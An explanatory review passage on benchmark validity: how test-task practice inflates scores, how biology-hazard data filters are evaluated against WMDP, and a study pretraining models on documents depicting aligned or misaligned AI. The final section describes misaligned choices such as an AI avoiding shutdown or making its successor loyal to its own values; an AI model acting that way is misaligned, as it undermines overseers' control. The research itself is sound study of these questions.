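A lead that isn't statistically significant may still exist, and how large it could be depends on the benchmark. In a second regression, the team estimated the part of the newer models' lead that test practice doesn't explain. On MMLU it was −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9, so a real lead of more than about 1.5 points is unlikely. On GSM8K it was 0.0 with a standard error of 3.2, so the data are compatible with a real lead of up to six points, which is still only about a third of the original 19.

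### Two checks with older models and other formats

If test practice explains the newer models' lead, practice should also produce such a lead among older models. The team fine-tuned a copy of each older model, except the smallest, for one pass over the practice data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These gaps were slightly larger than the newer models' lead, perhaps because every copy had practised, whereas some newer models may not have. When the team gave both the copies and the originals further practice, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

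They also trained a classifier to predict whether a model was old or new from its compute and its accuracy. On GSM8K, the classifier was right 73.9% of the time. When the older models had first been trained on 64,000 practice examples, it was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. These results don't prove that the newer models' lead came from practice, but they show that practice is enough to produce a lead of that size.

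The second check is more informative because it also provides evidence about leakage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored the models on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in the usual cloze form, then rewrote the same questions in MMLU's lettered format. They also rewrote MMLU's questions in cloze form. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in points. For gaps that are not significant, it shows only the size, not which group was ahead.

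| Benchmark and format | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, cloze | 0.1 | – |
| ARC-Challenge, by letter | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | – |
| HellaSwag, by letter | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.8 | – |
| MMLU, by letter | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Memorising ARC's answers from leaked copies probably doesn't explain the newer models' lead, because they led only when they had to pick a letter. The cloze format has the same questions and correct answers, and it scores a model on the text of the right answer, which is what a model would have memorised. Memorisation should therefore have put the newer models ahead in cloze form too. Their lead also became insignificant after training on questions from other benchmarks, which would not have given older models the ARC answers that newer ones had memorised.

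A model that had memorised the test items along with their answer letters might also gain only in the lettered format. Two harder benchmarks make this unlikely as a general explanation. GPQA's makers restrict access to its questions, and MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, was too new for much of it to have leaked. Newer models led significantly on both, but after fine-tuning the gap was 0.2 points or less. Leakage may still have helped particular models, which an average over 56 models wouldn't show.

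The GPQA result complicates using a second benchmark to tell general gains from specific ones. Skill at picking answer letters carries over from MMLU to GPQA and to a version of ARC with lettered answers, but it isn't knowledge of science. A developer who checked an MMLU gain from this skill on another lettered benchmark would wrongly count it as general. The second benchmark has to use a different format as well as different questions.

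### Does fine-tuning hide real differences?

One objection is that extra training before a test helps models that know little about the subject much more than models that already know it. If so, the adjustment would remove differences in real knowledge along with differences in test practice. This objection is much weaker for MMLU than for GSM8K.

Wang and Heckel (2026) point out in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the practice questions for MMLU are largely reading comprehension. A model seems unlikely to learn MMLU's law or medicine from them. After fine-tuning, models with more pretraining compute still scored higher, and the regression fitted the MMLU scores better than before (R² rose from 0.943 to 0.989). If fine-tuning had removed differences in knowledge, it should also have removed the differences between small and large models.

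The cloze version of MMLU provides a check without fine-tuning, and the newer models had no significant lead there either. Cloze scores are lower and closer together, so any gap should look smaller. If guessing scores 25% in both formats, Lee and colleagues' averages imply that cloze scoring shrinks a model's margin over guessing by about three fifths. A 7.3-point lead that reflected knowledge would then shrink to nearly 3 points, but the observed gap was 0.8. This estimate is rough and relies on a different set of models, but compression alone probably doesn't explain the missing lead.

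A later study by the same group, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), adds support. It measured how well models predicted encyclopaedia articles, forum posts and scientific papers from 2025, written after the models' release. For base models, the ranking on this task before any fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seems to have revealed a difference that already existed. The agreement was much weaker for instruction-tuned models, as the researchers expected, because instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

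The objection is strong for GSM8K, because six hundred thousand mathematics examples teach mathematics as well as a format. If the newer models had learned to solve word problems in pretraining and the older ones learned it from the fine-tuning, the two groups would end up level even though the newer models really had been better at word problems beforehand. The result would then show that the skill is easy to add through fine-tuning, but not that the newer models had lacked it.

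On the most difficult level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the same fine-tuning cut the newer models' lead by only a third. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, the lead fell by 19%, to 2.4 points. Both remaining leads were significant. The team suspects that the practice data didn't suit these tests, because it had few formulas in the notation that MATH uses and its questions mostly had four options. When they removed six wrong options from every MMLU-Pro question, the remaining lead fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant, which supports their explanation for that test. They ran no such test for MATH, and a real advantage in mathematics would explain that result equally well.

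Fine-tuning at the standard settings also lowered the accuracy of some newer models: Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B, two OLMo models and the Qwen 2 family. Using those settings throughout would have closed the gap partly by making these models worse, so the team used a learning rate ten times smaller for them. As a further check, they tried five learning rates on every newer model and kept whichever gave the best MMLU score, while leaving the older models as they were. This moved the newer models from half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead, which is still a small difference.

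Comparing models at equal compute may hide another kind of improvement. Llama 2 70B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 29 per parameter, and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion, almost 1,900 per parameter. The two took similar amounts of compute and scored about the same. Training so small a model on so much text is normally an inefficient way to get a high score for a given compute budget, but developers do it because small models are cheaper to run. If newer models matched older ones despite that handicap, something else about them had probably improved, and better data is a natural candidate. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the match "noteworthy" but don't estimate how much improvement it implies.

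### No separate figure for data selection

The study defines training on the test task broadly, to include instruction data in pretraining, text rewritten as questions and answers, and data chosen by benchmark trials. The regression represents all of these with one variable, the date. Gemma and Llama 3, the study's examples of selection by benchmark trials, account for only three of the roughly 20 newer models, though other developers may well have selected data this way without announcing it. The 7.3 and 19.1 points are therefore the combined effect of several practices and can't be used to measure the effect of data selection alone.

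The team suggests that selection works partly in the same way. They write that supposedly higher-quality datasets may do well because they "simply contain more test task data", and give DCLM-Baseline as an example. This is a reasonable conjecture, but it probably can't explain all the gains from such filters. Small base models are usually given multiple-choice tests in cloze form, where practice at picking letters doesn't help, and the filters still raised scores on school science considerably.

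A simple, direct test would be to take models of the same size, trained with the same compute on differently filtered text, give them all the same practice, and measure how much of the gap between them remains. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues didn't do this, because they worked with models that other people had already trained.

### Later work on equal preparation

Zhang and colleagues tested whether benchmarks rank models more similarly when all the models have had equal preparation. They fine-tuned each of 61 models separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They call this method train-before-test. They then ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ rose from 0.52 without the fine-tuning to 0.76 with it, and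 agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks placed a given pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time after fine-tuning, up from about 76%.

After fine-tuning, agreement among the mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. The increase was especially large for NQ-Open, a test of factual recall, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks went from 0.23 to 0.74. A single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and models with more pretraining compute tended to score higher on it. The researchers think many of the models' apparent specialities come from unequal exposure to the tasks.

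That may be right, but two features of the study make the method look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and even benchmarks that otherwise produce different rankings should place a very large model above a very small one. A developer comparing datasets at a single model size can't count on rankings this consistent.

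Finding suitable practice data is also difficult. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. An evaluator could therefore change the result of an adjusted comparison by choosing different practice data.

Wang and Heckel's alternative needs no training set and uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. The model first practises on a single solved example to learn the format, then works through the benchmark's questions repeatedly without seeing the answers. It earns a reward whenever its answer to a question matches the one it gives most often. Accuracy on MATH500 varied by less than a point depending on the example chosen. To check whether practising on the test questions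 inflated the scores, Wang and Heckel also let models practise on half of the questions and scored them on both halves. The two scores were nearly the same.

They used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason better. Those researchers reported an average lead of 27 points over the base model. Most of that lead disappeared after equal preparation, although the versions based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's output, stayed ahead. This exception suggests that the adjustment preserves at least some real differences. But all the versions share the same pretraining, so the result concerns later training, not the choice of pretraining data. The earlier objection also applies, since practice by reinforcement learning might itself have taught the base model to reason.

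Equal preparation might also change what developers do. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) treat a leaderboard as a game in which each developer gains from a higher rank but uses resources on any practice it gives its model. They prove that under current rules there is generally no stable outcome. If two models are close, the developer of the weaker one can overtake with a little extra practice. The developer of the stronger one can respond with more, but once the rival gives up, the extra practice is wasted, and the developer does better to cut back until the rival returns. If the organiser first gives every model enough practice, further practice hardly helps. Under the paper's assumptions, developers then do best by adding none, and the ranking reflects ability.

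In their example with five sizes of Qwen2.5, the organiser's practice took 3,000 training steps, after which a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more to overtake the next model. Those five models differ a lot in size. Rivals on a real leaderboard are often much closer, so overtaking would usually take fewer steps. The game also lets developers adjust only benchmark-specific practice, whereas choosing pretraining data by benchmark scores changes a model's underlying ability and its fit to the test at the same time.

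### Costs, and models released since 2024

Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, while testing them took about 400. Many recent benchmarks have no training questions, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. A developer with unusually good private practice data could also stay ahead after all the models were fine-tuned on public data. Zhang and colleagues recommend equal preparation in addition to ordinary testing, because it measures what a model could do after adaptation. Someone who will use a model without adapting it has good reason to prefer the ordinary score.

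There is less evidence for recent models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got similar results for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, but those models also date from 2024 or earlier. The newest models in the train-before-test study are from the generation of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, and none has more than 14 billion parameters. The group now runs LM-Harmony, a public leaderboard based on the same principle. Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and an author of all three of the group's studies, published a book on benchmarks in October 2026. In it he argues that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, not the scores, and that their influence on training now complicates direct comparisons.

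None of the follow-ups repeats the regression with a later dividing line, and the result would be hard to interpret. In 2023, a large group of models with little test practice could still serve as a baseline. If nearly every developer now includes such practice, newer and older models could look equal before any adjustment, and the differences that matter would be in how much practice each model had. The original regression compared models at equal compute, so it did not imply that models had stopped improving. Models with more compute scored higher both before and after fine-tuning.

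Equal practice would take the least compute in data selection, where the models are small. It would also make some benchmarks usable with less pretraining compute. Without practice, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU only at around 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly that of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the compute of a Pythia model with 410 million. A developer comparing two corpora could give each small trial model the same practice before scoring it. A corpus that won only because it was full of quiz questions should then lose much of its advantage. Equal practice wouldn't remove a bias towards the topics a benchmark covers, and detecting that bias requires a test on other topics.

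## Removing hazardous biology from the data and testing for it

Developers who remove text about dangerous biology from pretraining data train a model on what is left and check that it does badly on a test of hazardous knowledge. If the filter and the test have too much in common, the model will look safer than it is.

### When a low score is the good result

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Developers usually publish the results in a document called a system card. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. The tests range from multiple-choice questions to trials in which people attempt a task with the model's help.

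If a hazard score is too high, the developer adds unnecessary safeguards, and biologists with legitimate questions get refusals. But a score that is too low can lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards, and if the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies. Companies therefore tend to use these tests to rule danger out. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company couldn't rule out that the model gave significant help with biological weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. Under a rule like that, a falsely low score is the worse error, because the company could mistake it for proof that the model is safe.

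### A filter and a test from the same papers

The most detailed public study of this kind of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. It tests whether a model pretrained without text about a hazardous subject stays ignorant of it, even when someone tries to train the knowledge in later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text.

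They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions test proxy knowledge, which is close to what someone would need to make a weapon but fairly harmless in itself. The benchmark's makers also released 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects, including the ones they used to write the questions.

O'Brien and colleagues built their filters from those papers. They had a language model list the technical terms in 15,231 of them, then dropped terms that were also common in general biology, leaving a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Their strong filter deleted any document containing two or more of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. Their weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it deleted flagged documents only if a classifier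 judged them hazardous, which removed 5.0% of the midtraining documents. The team trained this classifier partly on the same papers and on versions of them rewritten as articles, lectures and exams.

This is benchmark-targeted selection in reverse, and the resulting test score could mislead. Suppose a developer wants a model to know nothing about picking locks. They take the manuals an examiner used to write a lock-picking test, list the technical terms, and delete every web page that uses at least two of them. If the manuals cover only padlocks, many pages about car locks will survive. The test score may drop to chance while the model can still help someone pick a car lock. As with score gains, only part of the drop reflects a general loss of lock-picking knowledge, and the rest is specific to this test.

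The *Deep Ignorance* filter was at least broad. On a labelled sample that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. A filter that deletes so much harmless text probably also deletes plenty of hazardous text that the benchmark's questions don't cover, which should keep the specific part small. But the 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the hazardous documents in the sample were other papers from the same collection or rewritten versions of them.

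### How far the scores fell

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 25 on every row.

| Questions | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of WMDP-Bio (1,273) | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| Guessable from the options alone (405) | 73.3 | 49.1 | 56.8 |
| The remaining questions (868) | 43.2 | 34.7 | 33.9 |
| Cloze version (1,076) | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
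| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

(The paper reports the same models' scores in several places, and the figures for the 868 questions vary by up to 0.7 points.)

The strong filter removed a little under half of the model's margin over guessing on the full test, and all of it on the cloze version. The model's MMLU score hardly changed, so the filter didn't simply make the model worse overall.

The full test is poorly suited to this purpose. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, higher than either filtered model. A model that scores 40% may therefore have learned some of the subject, or it may have learned none of it and only picked up a tendency to choose long answers. The team ran several checks to find out what the lower scores meant.

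### What each check rules out

The team gave three larger models the four options without the question, and they still got between 50% and 55% right. The team then removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly. On the remaining 868, the filtered models also score about nine points below the unfiltered one, so the drop isn't confined to questions that are easy to guess from the options.

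The "Robust" subset is less clean than its name implies. Subtracting the published figures shows that the three larger models still got 27% to 34% of its 868 questions right without reading them. A model of that size that wasn't used to filter the questions would probably do better, because the team had removed the ones on which these three did well. The filtered models' 34% or 35% may therefore reflect very little knowledge of biology.

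The 405 discarded questions also seem to measure more than test-taking tricks. The strong filter lowered the score on them by 24 points, much more than on the 868 questions that were kept. If a model could answer the discarded questions with tricks alone, removing biology papers shouldn't have mattered so much. A likely explanation is that a model that knows the subject can often spot the one true statement among four, even without seeing the question.

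In cloze form, a model can't raise its score by comparing the answer options. The team had to leave out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and D" as an answer. Both filtered models scored within about 1.3 standard errors of chance. This rules out format as the full explanation for the unfiltered model's advantage.

But the unfiltered model scored only 36.3%, so its score could fall by only 11 points before reaching chance. Once a model is at chance, the test can't distinguish no knowledge from a little knowledge that the format is too hard to reveal. The cloze version is hard even for better models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 46.3% on it, compared with 72.4% on the full test. This floor is a more serious problem for a hazard test than for a capability benchmark, because a falsely low score could hide hazardous knowledge.

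**Practice on the test task.** A filter that deletes biology exams might leave a model with less practice at multiple-choice questions. Before testing, the team therefore fine-tuned both models on the same set of about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, from which the blocklist had removed anything hazardous. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model gained 2.1 points and the weakly filtered model gained 2.0. The gap stayed at almost ten points, so unequal familiarity with the format explains essentially none of it. Both models had already been trained on 8.4 billion tokens of instruction data in midtraining, which is probably why the extra practice raised their scores so little.

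Further training on the removed subject tests whether the knowledge is absent or only suppressed. Some safety methods applied after pretraining lower a model's hazard score without removing much knowledge from its weights, and a little more training raises the score again. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with one such method, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. They trained all the models further on the WMDP papers, for up to about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as long as models protected by post-training methods had in earlier work. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models seem not to have learned most of what the test covers.

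Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the effect of the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing time if the attacker already had suitable text. In their own experiments with specialised biology models, further training restored nearly all of the lost performance for about $80 at most. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but argue that the main obstacle is getting the text. They say the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble.

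For specialised biology models, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) adds a check for the removed knowledge in a model's internal representations, instead of relying on its outputs.

All the checks on the *Deep Ignorance* models use WMDP questions, WMDP papers or both. Together they are good evidence that the filtered models have less knowledge of what those papers contain. They don't measure the models' knowledge of hazardous subjects that the papers leave out.

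### Open books and false documents

Two further experiments in the same study show how loosely the score and the danger can be connected.

For one test, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers. They posed each question twice, once alone and once with the abstract that contained the answer. Given the abstract, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them. A closed-book test therefore understates what a filtered model can do when it has a search tool or a user who can supply documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with access to such documents could read them without the model, so its help might add little. That is probably right for simple facts, but less clearly so for a long technical paper that a novice can't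 follow. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstracts, but this effect disappeared after further training on the subject.

In the other experiment, the team tried to teach the models false information rather than just keep them ignorant. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers with false information and added the results to the midtraining data. One version had subtle errors, and the other was close to nonsense. The false documents often raised scores on the hazard test, which should have fallen or stayed the same.

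The team did not expect this. They guess that biology-like text made the models familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them exploit patterns in the questions without knowing the answers. Some true statements may also have survived the rewriting, since the instructions for the subtle version were to leave common knowledge unchanged. Nobody has determined how much each explanation accounts for the result.

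If the guess is right, it weakens the check on test practice. A filter that deletes thousands of pages full of biological terms removes this kind of familiarity along with the facts, and the practice questions couldn't restore it because the team had passed them through the same blocklist. Part of the ten-point gap could then come from lost fluency with the vocabulary. Further training on real papers wouldn't show how much either, because it would restore fluency and facts together.

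### When the filter and the test have different sources

A cleaner experiment would define the hazardous subject without reference to the test. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, came close to this, with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They labelled medical text using patterns inside a language model and chose the filter's threshold on held-out web text, so the medical exams they later used for testing apparently did not influence the filter. They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One version of the filter removed whole documents, and the other removed only individual tokens.

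The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects. All of them had the same practice with multiple-choice questions beforehand, and cloze scoring gave similar results. Because the filter had no special connection to the exams, this is the best evidence that a fall in such scores can be mostly due to a general loss of knowledge of the subject.

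The exam scores alone would have given an evaluator little reason to suspect how much the two filters differed. When the models wrote free answers to common health questions, a judge model rated the answers after token filtering as ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering had a milder effect. The gap was even larger in how well the models predicted medical articles. After token filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter model did only as well as an unfiltered model with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. After document filtering, which *Deep Ignorance* also used, the figure was about one thirtieth.

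Rathi and Radford also found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same in biology models. In the biology models, too, the result depended on the test. Filtering made even small models worse at predicting the kind of data that had been removed, but only the two largest models were significantly worse on a practical prediction task.

In an experiment at the other extreme, the benchmark influenced nearly every step. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic compared several classifiers for finding CBRN text. They had no labelled documents, so they used a Claude model's answers to WMDP questions as harmful examples and its answers to MMLU science questions as harmless ones. They then pretrained models on filtered data and used the models' WMDP and MMLU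 scores to choose a filter and its threshold.

The chosen filter lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because it removes a third of the model's margin over random guessing. The drop is small in absolute terms, at 2.9 points, and the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to lose, at least as measured by this test. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of it might be due to a closer match between the filter and the test.

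The team's most useful result was that the classifier best at recognising the synthetic examples failed as a filter. It had an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 means no errors, but when the team added it as a second step after another classifier, the filtered model scored slightly higher on WMDP than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. So a filter can recognise answers to a benchmark's questions almost perfectly and still miss the text from which models learn those answers.

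### Data chosen for science benchmarks

Selecting data by benchmark scores could also raise hazard scores. A developer who keeps whatever text improves scores on school and university science may also keep some hazardous text. A direct test would be to train models on the same pool with and without selection for science benchmarks, then score both on a hazard test. It is unclear whether anyone has done this.

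Two findings give indirect reason to expect an effect. O'Brien and colleagues left two MMLU subjects out of their measure of harmless biology because they overlap so much with WMDP-Bio, so a developer who targets MMLU is already targeting a small part of the hazard test. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly harmed knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. If removing hazardous text damages ordinary knowledge, adding text of one kind may well improve knowledge of both.

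*Deep Ignorance* comes closest to deliberately choosing data to raise WMDP-Bio scores. The team needed an unfiltered model that knew enough for a filter to make a visible difference, so they designed the midtraining mix to "indirectly optimize" for the benchmark. Academic text made up 30% of the mix, and the share of science was higher than in OLMo 2's. The unfiltered model scored above 50% on the full test, as intended. But they trained no comparison model on a mix with less science, so the number of points this choice of data added is unknown.

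Such a rise would be hard to interpret even if it were measured, because more capable models tend to have higher hazard scores anyway. The same pattern complicates tests of misaligned behaviour. If a developer selects data for science and then filters out hazards, the selection could raise the hazard score while the filter lowers it, and a low total could hide a gain in knowledge of subjects that the filter doesn't cover. The argument is more speculative for coding benchmarks, since code shares little subject matter with biology. It would be more natural to look for their effect in tests of hacking.

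### From a test score to help in a laboratory

Everything so far concerns whether a benchmark score reflects what a model knows. The danger also depends on whether that knowledge helps anyone in practice, and the largest trial on that question found that it helped much less than the benchmarks might suggest.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble work biosecurity experts worry about. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The researchers had picked these models for their high scores on biology benchmarks, on which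 the best models were already beating experts.

Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The people with access did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In a post hoc statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.6.

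The trial was too small to show that the models were harmless. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard approximation, detecting a doubling of a 6.6% success rate with 80% power and a one-sided test would take around 250 people in each group. The models are also well over a year old, and today's are much stronger.

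Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmark scores and the study's results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Participants may also have underused the models, since 40% of those with access never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe.

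A benchmark score may exaggerate how much a model helps a novice and, after data filtering, understate how much the model knows. There's no reason to expect these opposite errors to cancel. The trial compared people with and without models, not filtered models with unfiltered ones, so it doesn't show how a change in WMDP-Bio score relates to help in a laboratory. Small trials wouldn't show this either. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists only one such trial among seven developers, in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan. Only a very large effect would stand out in groups that small.

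### What developers say about their filters

Several large developers say they filter hazardous text, but they disclose little about how. In its model card for an open-weight model, quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing an existing CBRN filter. In the same article, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, says companies avoid describing their pretraining because of competition and concern about copyright.

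O'Brien and colleagues looked at statements from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. None gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, by what method, or how anyone had checked that the filter worked. Chen and colleagues' post, published the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, gives more of these details than the system cards do, but it reports an experiment, not the method used for a released model.

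The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is no more specific about biology. It describes pretraining filters for duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

The most important missing detail for interpreting a hazard score is how the filter was built. If a developer used WMDP to build or tune it, a low WMDP score is weak evidence of safety, and a test written from other sources would be much more informative. The score deserves more trust if the developer never consulted WMDP. A system card could state whether the developer used WMDP in one sentence, without revealing anything dangerous.

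## Adding documents about AI behaviour and testing for misalignment

Developers can remove text to lower a hazard score, using filters like those in *Deep Ignorance*, or add text to improve a safety score. The clearest published case of adding text concerns misalignment, so its tests measure a model's behavioural tendencies rather than its knowledge.

The web is full of films about rogue machines, news stories about chatbots behaving badly, and research papers on models that deceive their developers. A model trained on this material and then prompted to act as an AI might behave like the AIs it depicts. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested the idea by pretraining models that differed only in the documents about AI in their training data.

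### Documents written from the test questions

The team first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 2,671 test questions from blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts about AI safety. Each question describes a dilemma for an AI and offers one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the current AI's values. The misaligned option usually offers the AI some advantage, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown.

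Other language models then wrote the training documents from a prompt containing the question, both options and an instruction about which one the AI should take. For each question they produced about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chooses well and about as many in which it chooses badly. The documents include news articles, lecture transcripts, research papers and science fiction. Each had to explain why the AI acted as it did and why it rejected the alternative, without quoting the options word for word.

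Generating documents for a benchmark's questions targets the benchmark about as directly as possible without copying them, and is closer to training on a test than to using one to choose data. Many of the documents would probably count as semantic duplicates under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition. Tice and colleagues anticipated this problem, so they had Claude write another 1,503 questions from a textbook on AI safety and generated no documents for those.

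The researchers trained four main 6.9-billion-parameter models, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model got ordinary text, and another got text from which a blocklist had removed most material about AI. The other two got ordinary text plus examples of either good or bad AI behaviour, which made up about 1% of tokens. Midtraining also gave every model a billion tokens of multiple-choice practice, so differences in how well the models knew the format shouldn't explain the differences in their results.

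The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, averaged over eight versions of each prompt with the options in both orders. The post-trained models had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Base model, targeted questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, targeted | Post-trained, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
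| AI discourse filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Bad examples added | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |

In the base models, the good examples cut misaligned choices by 36 points on the targeted questions and 34 on the held-out ones. The bad examples added 6 points on the targeted questions and none on the held-out ones.

A model that answered at random would score 50%. So would a model that always picked the first option, because the team averaged over both orders. The unfiltered model favoured one position more than any of the others did, so its 45% baseline is weak evidence that it is disposed to misbehave nearly half the time. Some of the fall to 9% may come from the model now responding to the content of the options.

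But guessing can't explain all of these results. When Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only in midtraining, the misaligned share rose to 67% on the targeted questions and 60% on the held-out ones. Training on another billion tokens, half of them bad examples, raised it to 74% and 68%. The same amount of training with good examples brought both figures below 1%. So the content of the documents shifts the answers in either direction, and a small amount late in training is enough to do it.

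### After post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, first on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The model with good examples still had a lower misalignment rate than the unfiltered one, at 9% against 34%. A further round of training on harmless coding and multiple-choice data left the rates roughly unchanged.

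The last row is odd because, after post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. The bad examples produced about half the improvement that good examples did on the targeted questions, and about two thirds on the held-out questions, so the message that AIs behave well can't fully explain the benefit of the good examples. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to suppress. Timing matters here too, since models that got the bad examples only late in training ended up worse than the unfiltered one.

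OLMo 2 7B, which was trained without these documents, made misaligned choices on 8% of the targeted questions and 4% of the held-out ones under the same instruction. Its training differed in many other ways, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it shows that an ordinary pipeline can reach a rate similar to the 9% above. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, and their error bars cover changes in the prompt but not differences between training runs.

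Adding the good examples lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. The team attributes the drop to the web text, which came from DCLM. DCLM's makers had tuned it on four of the seven benchmarks, so the team reasons that adding almost anything to it should move the model away from that optimum. The results only partly fit this explanation. The model with good examples throughout training lost an average of 7 points on the four tuned benchmarks and 1 point on the other three, but a version that combined the good examples with filtering lost 3 points on the tuned benchmarks and 2 on the others, so the pattern may be noise.

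### A better disposition or a learned response

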